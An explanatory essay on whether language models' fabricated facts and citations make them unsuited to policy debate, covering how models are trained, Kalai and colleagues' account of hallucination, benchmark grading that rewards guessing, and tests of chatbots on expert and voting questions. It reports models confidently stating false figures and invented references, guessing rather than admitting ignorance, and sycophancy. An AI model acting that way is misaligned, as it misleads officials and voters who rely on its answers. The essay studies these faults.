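# Fabricated facts and citations in language models as an argument against using them in policy debate

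## The argument and what it assumes

Language models are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on them. Since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, ministers, officials and voters have used these products to look up facts about public policy, draft arguments and ask for ideas. Critics object that the models make up figures and references, and that a system which learns from existing writing has nothing new to contribute. Some conclude that the models have no proper place in policy debate.

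An invented example shows the first fault in its simplest form. A city councillor preparing for a debate on a rent cap asks a model how earlier caps affected the supply of rented homes. The model answers that supply fell by 11.4 per cent within four years across six mid-sized cities, and cites Halvorsen and Pike (2019) in the *Review of Municipal Rent Studies*. Neither the article nor the journal exists, and nobody ever measured the 11.4 per cent. The councillor could not tell this from the wording, which includes an exact figure and a dated reference, and could quote both in the debate that evening. In a real case, Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that a model's summary of one of his papers attributed to it a 27 per cent gain in memory, though the study had nothing to do with memory.

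### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute how probable each token is to come next, given the text so far. The software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred of these steps.

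Developers set the parameters in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate the training corpus, a body of existing text that typically includes web pages, books and computer code. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the training procedure assigns a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. By the end the parameters hold a good deal of grammar, style and factual knowledge, but in a diffuse form. The model has no stored set of documents in which it could look up Halvorsen and Pike and find them missing.

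After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers change this in later stages, called post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its attempts, and give it problems with checkable solutions. They then adjust its parameters to make answers that score well more likely. Much of the even, helpful tone that users know comes from post-training.

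A plausible false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Digital Watch's *When language models fabricate truth*, an explainer for general readers, attributes hallucinations to a design that generates the most likely next word rather than the correct one. This describes pretraining fairly but leaves out post-training, which can reward correct answers. A fuller explanation involves the statistics of rare facts and how developers score guesses compared with admissions of ignorance.

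In retrieval, software uses the question to search for documents, usually on the web, and places them in the prompt for the model to read before it answers. The councillor's model might then have had real housing studies to work from, and the councillor would have had links to open. The search may still return poor or irrelevant documents, and the model may misreport good ones. Digital Watch lists retrieval among the methods that can improve reliability, but says no method has eliminated hallucinations.

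### The argument in five steps

Policy debate, or policy deliberation, is public discussion of what a government should do, in which participants give reasons and evidence that others can test. It takes place in parliamentary committees, council chambers, newspapers, public consultations and online forums. The argument against using language models in policy debate runs as follows.

1. Language models fabricate facts and sources.
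2. They do so with apparent confidence, in the same tone they use for the truth.
3. Policy debate depends on evidence that others can trust.
4. Language models draw on existing text, and so offer nothing new.
5. Therefore language models are unsuited to policy debate.

Steps 1 to 3 are about reliability and step 4 is about novelty. These are two independent arguments, because a model might have or lack original ideas whether or not its facts and citations are accurate.

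Dan MacQuillan's *Public policymaking*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, comes closest to making the whole argument. On step 1 he goes further than most critics. He writes that a model that makes something up is working exactly as designed, because its training taught it to emulate language and not to understand it, and that readers project onto the output whatever meaning it seems to have. On step 2 he calls AI's outputs "apparently authoritative", although his example there is an algorithm that labels a family as troubled, not a chatbot. On step 3 he holds that good policy must be grounded in reality and that AI's computations cut that connection. On step 4 he describes AI's inferences as engines for "rehashing the status quo". He concludes that AI cannot deal with the structural problems that block real change.

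MacQuillan also has grounds outside the five steps that would apply even if models never got a fact wrong. He objects to the electricity that data centres take from housing developments, and to the leverage that very large models give the few companies able to build them.

Erik Gahner's blog post *Novel ideas and LLMs*, written when GPT-4 was his preferred model, defends step 4 more bluntly. It starts from the axiom that language models cannot, by definition, provide novel ideas, so an idea that a model can produce is not novel. Gahner applied this test to a post he had once published, which gave ten reasons why opinion polls can differ from election results. When ChatGPT produced a somewhat similar ten on request, he decided that his post had not been novel. He acknowledges that this is a negative definition and that readers may object. His second reason does not depend on it. He argues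 that the more novel an idea is, the more people disagree about its value, while developers tune models towards answers on which human raters agree, which makes the models predictable. Gahner is writing about ideas in general, not policy, and he otherwise rather admires the models, calling ChatGPT a lifesaver for some of his programming.

In November 2026, UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) and University College London presented a report on AI and climate science at the COP31 climate conference. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, made a version of the argument that is not concerned with novelty in an interview in Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). She said that models often "sound really authoritative" without always being right, and that climate evidence informs policy, feeds into the negotiations and needs to be reliable.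 These claims amount to steps 1 to 3. Her conclusion is milder than step 5, since she said AI should be one source of information among several, and not the primary one.

"Unsuited" therefore covers a range of conclusions. MacQuillan wants what he calls decomputing, a deliberate reduction in society's dependence on large-scale computation. Verdadero wants fact-checking and continued trust in experts. Others reject using the models for only one task. Students on a public policy course at the Australian National University used an early version of ChatGPT to write a brief for a government minister. In ANU's *AI has policymaking potential, but it can’t brief a minister*, the researchers who studied the exercise ruled out using it for briefing but left room for other uses. Evidence that refutes the strongest of these conclusions might not refute the weakest.

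### Three jobs in a debate

The argument tends to treat three uses of a model as one, though its steps do not apply equally to supplying facts, making arguments and suggesting proposals. In the rent-cap debate, the councillor asked for a fact, with a source, about what happened to supply after earlier caps. The councillor could instead have asked for an argument, such as that a cap lowers the return on letting, so some landlords sell up and the cap helps existing tenants by making it harder for others to find a home. Another option was to ask for a proposal, such as a cap that exempts every new building for its first fifteen years.

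People who study official use of chatbots make similar distinctions. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, asks officials in its guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, to take care wherever a chatbot's selection of material, framing of arguments or emphasis on particular ideas might influence a decision. Maria Perez-Ortiz, the senior author of the climate research at University College London, urges caution in moving from asking AI what is known about climate change to asking what to do about it (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*).

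Politicians' own use of chatbots spans all three. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* collects the little that is publicly known. After a freedom of information request by *New Scientist*, the British government released seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. One asked for the definition of digital inclusion, which is a matter of fact. Another asked why small and medium-sized British businesses are slow to adopt AI, and any answer to that is partly an argument. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots, Claude in particular. He dictates loose thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times. In reply to a request from AlgorithmWatch, his ministry stated that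 he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

| Step | Supplying facts | Supplying arguments | Supplying proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fabrication | Bears directly | Bears on factual premises | Bears on evidence for the proposal |
| 2. Apparent confidence | Bears directly | Bears on factual premises | Bears on forecasts of its effects |
| 3. Need for evidence others can trust | Bears directly | Bears on factual premises | Bears on evidence for the proposal |
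| 4. Nothing new | Does not bear | Bears weakly | Bears directly |

Step 4 doesn't matter when the model is used for facts. The councillor wants the figure on rented homes that is already on record, so a system that faithfully reproduced existing text would be ideal. Here the argument depends on steps 1 to 3, which make assumptions about people as well as models. An invented figure does damage only if the person who receives it passes it on unchecked, as has happened with the official documents that *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes. If the councillor looks up every reference first, the complaint becomes that the model saved less work than it seemed to.

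Step 3 is also less simple than it looks, because people can trust evidence either because they trust whoever supplied it or because they can check it themselves. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact applies a demanding version of the standard in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 assessment that holds chatbots to what the charity expects of people in public life. Its staff score whether an answer is accurate, and separately whether it conveys uncertainty, attributes its claims to good sources and distinguishes fact from opinion. A correct figure can therefore still fall short if the answer states it too firmly and gives no source.

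Arguments are easier than factual claims to judge without trusting their author. The councillor can read the reasoning about landlords and look for gaps in it, whoever or whatever wrote it. But most policy arguments rest on some factual premise, such as the claim that landlords sell up, and the first three steps apply fully to that premise. Step 4 hardly applies to arguments, because even a century-old argument can be one that nobody in the room has raised.

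A proposal is neither true nor false, so a model cannot fabricate one in the sense of step 1, though it can fabricate evidence that the proposal worked in another city. Step 4 matters most for proposals, and the critics use "new" in at least two senses. Gahner means an idea that a model could not have produced from existing text, while MacQuillan means a departure from present arrangements of power. The remedies MacQuillan suggests, people's councils and popular assemblies, are old enough that they would probably fail Gahner's test. Under either meaning, step 4 counts against a model only if the debate needs a new idea of that kind. A council deadlocked over a rent cap may need only a scheme that another country tried decades ago and that no councillor has heard of.

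The five steps leave out another objection to machine-made proposals. Kitson reports that the UNESCO and University College London researchers doubt that language models are a reliable tool for developing climate policy, because robust policy requires an understanding of how different measures interact. A proposal can be original and rest on sound figures but still fail for this reason.

Step 5 does not follow from the first four steps alone. Even if a model were useless for facts and for new proposals, someone would still have to show that it was useless for arguments too, or that the harm it does in the first two jobs outweighs any good in the third. The conclusion also seems to assume that nobody checks the model's references. It leaves open whether the model should be compared with a housing economist or held to the lower standard of a hurried adviser with a search engine and an hour.

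Not all critics of official chatbot use treat fabrication as the main problem. AlgorithmWatch classes hallucination among the obvious, surface-level risks and notes with approval that government guidance already warns against it. The group worries more that models adjust their answers to what the user seems to prefer (sycophancy), treat identical content differently depending on the source attached to it, and present institutional assumptions as neutral fact. These faults mostly affect how arguments are framed, the task to which steps 1 to 4 apply least, and an official who checked every figure and citation could still miss them.

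## Why language models state false figures, and how often

The councillor's model could have replied that it had no reliable figure for rented homes after earlier caps. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models tend to produce a figure anyway. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth at Georgia Tech. They attribute the problem partly to the statistics of pretraining and partly to how developers grade models afterwards.

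In the opening example of "Why Language Models Hallucinate", the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Producing true statements and recognising them

The argument about pretraining compares producing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Judging is a yes-or-no classification problem, which statisticians have studied for decades. Kalai and colleagues show that producing true statements is at least as hard as judging them, so whatever makes judging hard will also make a model produce falsehoods.

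A model assigns a probability to every possible statement, which means that anyone can use it as a judge. Choose a cut-off, accept every statement to which the model gives a higher probability, and reject the rest. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1/|E|. They then give the judge a test in which half the statements are true, and turn up as often as they do in the corpus, while the other half are random picks from E. The share that the judge gets wrong is the misclassification rate. For any model that learned from a corpus of true statements only, they prove that

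error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model produces is false. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the corpus.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model produces false statements. Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of the statements in E. Each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. Suppose it also rejects a fifth of the true statements in the test. If the model's probabilities match the corpus overall, then about a fifth of the model's output also consists of statements below the cut-off. Few true statements are available below the cut-off compared with false ones, so nearly all of that fifth is false. Adding the two amounts gives the bound. The bound includes a factor of 2 because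 true and false statements each make up half the test, so the misclassification rate counts each kind of mistake at half weight.

The correction terms are often small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. (With only one possible wrong answer, as in a true-or-false question, the term is so large that the bound is useless, and Kalai and colleagues treat multiple choice separately.)

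The term δ is the gap between the share of the corpus above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it. A small gap is a weak form of calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. Pretraining tends to close the gap. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, multiplying all those probabilities by a common factor would reduce the training penalty, and training adjusts the model to reduce that penalty. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good answers, and less so after it.

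In the extreme case, the corpus contains no evidence about a fact, and the judge can do no better than guess at random. Its misclassification rate is then one half, and the bound implies that nearly everything the model produces about such facts is false.

### Figures that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn from examples. A particular council's spending on road repairs in a particular year follows too little of a pattern, if any, for a model to infer the figure. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary and relate a model's error rate on them to the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once in the corpus. After pretraining, a calibrated model should err on questions about arbitrary facts at roughly the singleton rate or more.

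Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 statements of local budget figures, and 200 of them give a figure that appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20 per cent. If the model is asked about local budgets in the same proportions as the corpus covers them, it should state a false figure at least about one time in five.

The reasoning goes back to an estimator devised by Alan Turing. When a fifth of a sample consists of things seen only once, the chance that the next item will be new is also about a fifth. So about a fifth of the questions will concern budgets that the corpus never mentioned, and the model has no grounds to prefer one plausible amount to another. The errors come from these questions, not from forgetting the 200 figures, which the model may well have memorised. It still gives an amount because it has learned to imitate text in which people state budget figures, and people seldom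 publish that they don't know one.

The full theorem has more correction terms than this rule of thumb. With N training examples, it guarantees with at least 99 per cent probability that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. At N = 1,000 the third term is about 2.4, which is far larger than the singleton rate of 0.2, so for a sample this small the theorem guarantees nothing. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the term shrinks to 0.12 and leaves a guaranteed error rate of about 8 per cent. With a hundred million it leaves a little over 18 per cent. The budget example is therefore an illustration of the mechanism and not a proof about any council's accounts.

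In their introduction, Kalai and colleagues describe 20 per cent of birthday facts appearing once, but their theorem calculates the singleton rate by dividing the number of such facts by the total number of mentions. If the corpus held 1,000 different budget figures, of which 200 appeared once and 800 appeared five times each, it would contain 4,200 mentions and the singleton rate would be only 4.8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so under their assumptions the singleton rate is a fair estimate of the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

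Those assumptions are strong. They require that the corpus contain no false statements, that each question have one right answer with one way of writing it, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the corpus. They also require answers to be random and independent of one another, which is only partly true of budgets, since last year's spending is a decent guide to this year's. A guess based on last year's spending would still be wrong if someone quoted it to the nearest thousand. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors without the assumption of a clean corpus or of a single way to write each fact. Even so, the practical conclusion seems right. A model will usually have a national unemployment rate, which appears in thousands of documents, but is less likely to have a small town's parking revenue, which may appear in only one.

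Language models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. A model can repeat mistakes and conspiracy theories from its corpus, although post-training removes some of these. It can also err when a question is unlike anything in the corpus, or when it is bad at the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, for example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. Errors of this last kind tend to decrease as models improve, but better reasoning cannot recover an unrecorded budget figure.

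### Why the bound leaves room for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, though people sometimes read results like these as proof that language models must always make things up. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system is consistent with the theorem because it is badly calibrated as an imitator of text. It says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in any corpus, so δ is large and the bound no longer implies any errors. In the budget example, a model that declined to answer about the unrecorded fifth of budgets would answer fewer questions but make no false statements about those budgets.

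Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue the opposite and offer several proofs that hallucination is inevitable for any computable model. One proof lists all the models and all the possible inputs, then defines a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's on the second, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input. Another uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running, which Turing showed no algorithm can answer in every case.

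The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mohsin and colleagues count any output other than the true one as a hallucination, and their halting proof allows the model to answer only yes or no. If "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, as it is for Kalai and colleagues, a model can fail to know something without stating a falsehood. The proofs also don't show how often a model will be wrong about housing supply or tax receipts, since the first one defines the truth specifically so that every model on its list gets something wrong. When Mohsin and colleagues discuss arbitrary facts such as dates and numerical constants, they say that a model must memorise each one separately and that there are too many, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues argue.

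### Why guessing survives post-training

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a false answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

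Two models might each know the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a benchmark. If Model A says "I don't know" to the other 40 and Model B guesses, getting one in ten right, A scores 60 and B scores 64, although B has made 36 false statements and A none. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by benchmark score will choose B. Kalai and colleagues compare this with students who bluff in written exams, except that students also learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences.

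"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from one to ten, but the scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some made-up content. The paper argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change much while the tests that decide a model's reputation reward guessing. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive either, because when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

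Kalai and colleagues prove the mathematical part of this claim, and they call the proof trivial. They infer the historical part, that current models guess because of how benchmarks are graded, from how common such grading is. They did not test this by training two models under different grading schemes and comparing them.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Each test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

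p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 at this point, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 per cent sure of a budget figure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70 per cent sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. At 75 per cent it makes no difference. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, while t = 0 brings back ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

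Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school and university entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that existing mainstream benchmarks should adopt an explicit confidence threshold for answering. One model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer may score best under some penalties and one that guesses more may score best under others, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair.

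### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science, and the humanities and social sciences. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), lists public policy and taxation among the sub-topics. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out ambiguous and easy ones, with the aim of keeping those that only an expert could answer. The models have no web search or other tools. They are instructed to answer only if confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

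Another language model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted answers. Jackson and colleagues then define:

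- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. A model therefore scores highest on the index by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

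In November 2025 only three of the 36 models in the test had an index above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39 per cent against Claude's 36, but had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent.

Models have improved a good deal since. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the revised test's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an index of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. On the older questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44, one point above Fable 5.1.

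Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, 68 per cent, but its hallucination rate is far from the lowest. Its index of 46 means that it answered 68 − 46 = 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 32 per cent, so its hallucination rate was 22/32, or about 69 per cent. When Fable 5.1 does not have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. More detailed figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) for the older questions fit the same pattern. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 per cent of those questions and answered 67.2 per cent correctly. Its hallucination rate was 72.6 per cent, so it answered 0.726 × 32.8, or 23.8 per cent, wrongly, and its index was about 43.

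The same method works backwards for Gemini 4 Carbon. Its index of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 per cent imply that it answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and about 5 per cent incorrectly. The shares in this table are percentages of all questions. Some are derived in this way, and they may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Index |
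|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (revised test) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (revised test) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 54 |

The useful figure to quote is the share of definite answers that are wrong. Leaving out partial answers, this is about one in four for Fable 5.1 (22 out of 90) and one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. But Gemini 4 Carbon also leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer.

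Which model is better depends on how much harm a false figure does. The index counts a wrong answer as exactly as harmful as a right one is useful. With the three-point penalty for t = 0.75, Fable 5.1 would score 68 − 3 × 22 = 2, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. This is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have answered more cautiously if the instructions had stated a heavier penalty. Whether Fable 5.1 is better than Fable 5 also depends on the harm done by false figures. On the older set, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 per cent while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so the index did not change. A minister's office might well prefer the older version because it gave fewer wrong answers.

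A low hallucination rate has little value on its own. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the older set, 1 per cent, which means it almost never gave a wrong answer to a question it failed to get right. But it is a very small model, and small models generally know few of the answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the revised test, 4 per cent, but is not among the top three on the index. Still, rates among recent models range from 4 to 69 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that guessing is built into the technology. Developers evidently have a lot of control over how often their models guess.

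Artificial Analysis publishes a tenth of the questions, so a developer could train a model on them. Across 86 models, the average scores on the public and private questions were within 0.2 points of each other, which suggests that such training hasn't distorted the results. A larger limitation is that the questions are hard by design and the models cannot look anything up, so a 22 per cent share of wrong answers is weak evidence of how often a chatbot misstates a well-known fact.

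### Longer conversations and web search

Error rates are much lower on easier tests. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with web search reached 95.1 per cent accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They also note that GPT-5 family models made unsupported claims about 1 per cent of the time on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects. They designed HalluHard to be closer to difficult professional use, so it asks specialised questions with follow-ups and requires citations.

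The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three rounds. Outside programming, the model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge picks out claims, searches the web for each source and reads its full text, including PDF files. It checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For programming, the judge assesses each response as a whole and marks it as a hallucination if it relies on software packages or functions that do not exist.

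This definition differs from the one in AA-Omniscience. A true claim can still count against the model on HalluHard if the cited source gives different information or none on the point. HalluHard's rates are therefore higher than the rate of false statements alone would be. On a little over 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97 per cent of the time about whether the source was right and 87.9 per cent of the time about whether the content was right. Two annotators agreed with each other about the content 92.5 per cent of the time.

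Without web search, the best models' average failure rates on this material were 60.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 in the mode where it reasons before answering. Web search reduced these to 30.2 and 38.2 per cent, though the improvement varied widely by subject.

| Hallucination rate, per cent | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with web search |
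|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped most on research papers and medical guidelines, which are probably the closest of the four areas to the evidence in a policy debate. It did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on programming. Search also did much more to help models cite real sources than to help them report those sources correctly. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent, while the share with unsupported content fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because many papers exist online mainly as PDFs, which the models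 could not open from the links they found.

Their other findings help explain where the errors come from. Larger and newer models did better, with an average error rate of 71.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 85.1 for its smallest version, GPT-5-nano. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.2 on legal cases, where the rate fell from 46.4 per cent with no reasoning to 25.7 with the most. The rate did not fall steadily, however (it was 28.8 at the low setting and 33.5 at the medium one), and Opus 4.5 stayed at around 45 per cent however much it reasoned. In the subjects that required citations, errors tended to become more frequent over the conversation. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in the first round came back in later ones, apparently because the model's earlier answers become part of its prompt and it builds on them. An official who spends an hour refining a brief with a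 chatbot is having the same kind of extended conversation.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure things, such as little-cited papers or works in local galleries, and some about things that do not exist. Models often abstained when the paper or artwork was invented, and were more likely to make up an answer when it was real but obscure. Drawing on Kalai and colleagues, Fan's team suggests that an obscure title leaves a faint trace in the training data, which makes a guess seem worthwhile, while an invented title leaves none. If this is right, the risk is greatest for the kind of evidence that local policy depends on, such as a single evaluation of a scheme in one city.

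The models in this comparison all date from 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, judging by the gains on AA-Omniscience since then, but how much better is uncertain because that benchmark does not test whether a model reports a source correctly.

### Answers to voters' questions

Neither benchmark tests the products citizens use on the questions citizens ask. Several groups tested those products before the American midterm elections of November 2026, mostly on how to vote. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran one such test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered it for the public broadcaster NPR, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results.

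The researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 per cent the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one answer Claude gave registration deadlines for a congressional district in Michigan that were later than the real ones.

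Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface that software developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar. If the API made a difference, the one-in-three figure overstates what visitors to Claude's website saw, but the comparison is evidence against a large effect. Anthropic also said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, which is a separate issue from getting deadlines right. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot answers election questions.

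Other tests in 2026 used broader definitions and produced higher numbers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that found nearly a third of answers about voting incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer may contain nothing false. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error. On that measure, an answer with twenty correct statements and one mistake counts as a failure. The States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, described the responses it tested as technically accurate, but complained that they left things out and often failed to send voters to official sources.

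Voting rules are hard for a language model to state correctly. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that they differ from state to state and often from county to county, and can change between elections. A county's deadline may appear in very few documents, the situation that Kalai and colleagues analyse. Their theory treats the truth as fixed, so it does not cover outdated deadlines. A model that remembers its training data perfectly will still give the wrong date if the deadline changed after that data was written. A chatbot that finds and uses current official pages should avoid most errors of this kind. Policy facts such as benefit rates, tax thresholds and the status of a bill go out of date in the same way.

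It is hard to say how far the voting results apply to policy debate, and people ask about policy much more often than about voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found, in a sample of 250,000 conversations, that 0.51 per cent of American conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting, while 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Many conversations in this larger group will involve facts better documented than a county's registration deadline, but others will involve figures at least as obscure.

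None of these error rates shows what people would have believed without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), one of the few tests to discuss that comparison, found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well on a similar assignment with a traditional search engine. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, said that traditional search tools were never perfectly useful or neutral either.

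## Invented, misattributed and unsupporting references

The councillor's Halvorsen and Pike (2019) is a fabricated reference: the work it names has never existed. Other errors are less obvious. A misattributed reference points to a real work but gives the wrong title, authors, journal, date or web address. An unsupporting reference identifies a real work correctly, but the work does not support the claim it is cited for. Searching for the title is usually enough to expose a fabricated reference, but detecting an unsupporting one requires reading the source.

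### How a model composes a reference

A model without retrieval writes a reference one token at a time, as it writes everything else. References are easy to generate this way because they follow a fixed pattern of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers, and the training data contains many likely entries for each position. A question about rent control makes the surnames of housing economists more probable, along with the names of housing journals and titles that contain "supply" or "evidence from". The model can fill every position with something likely even if no document contains that combination.

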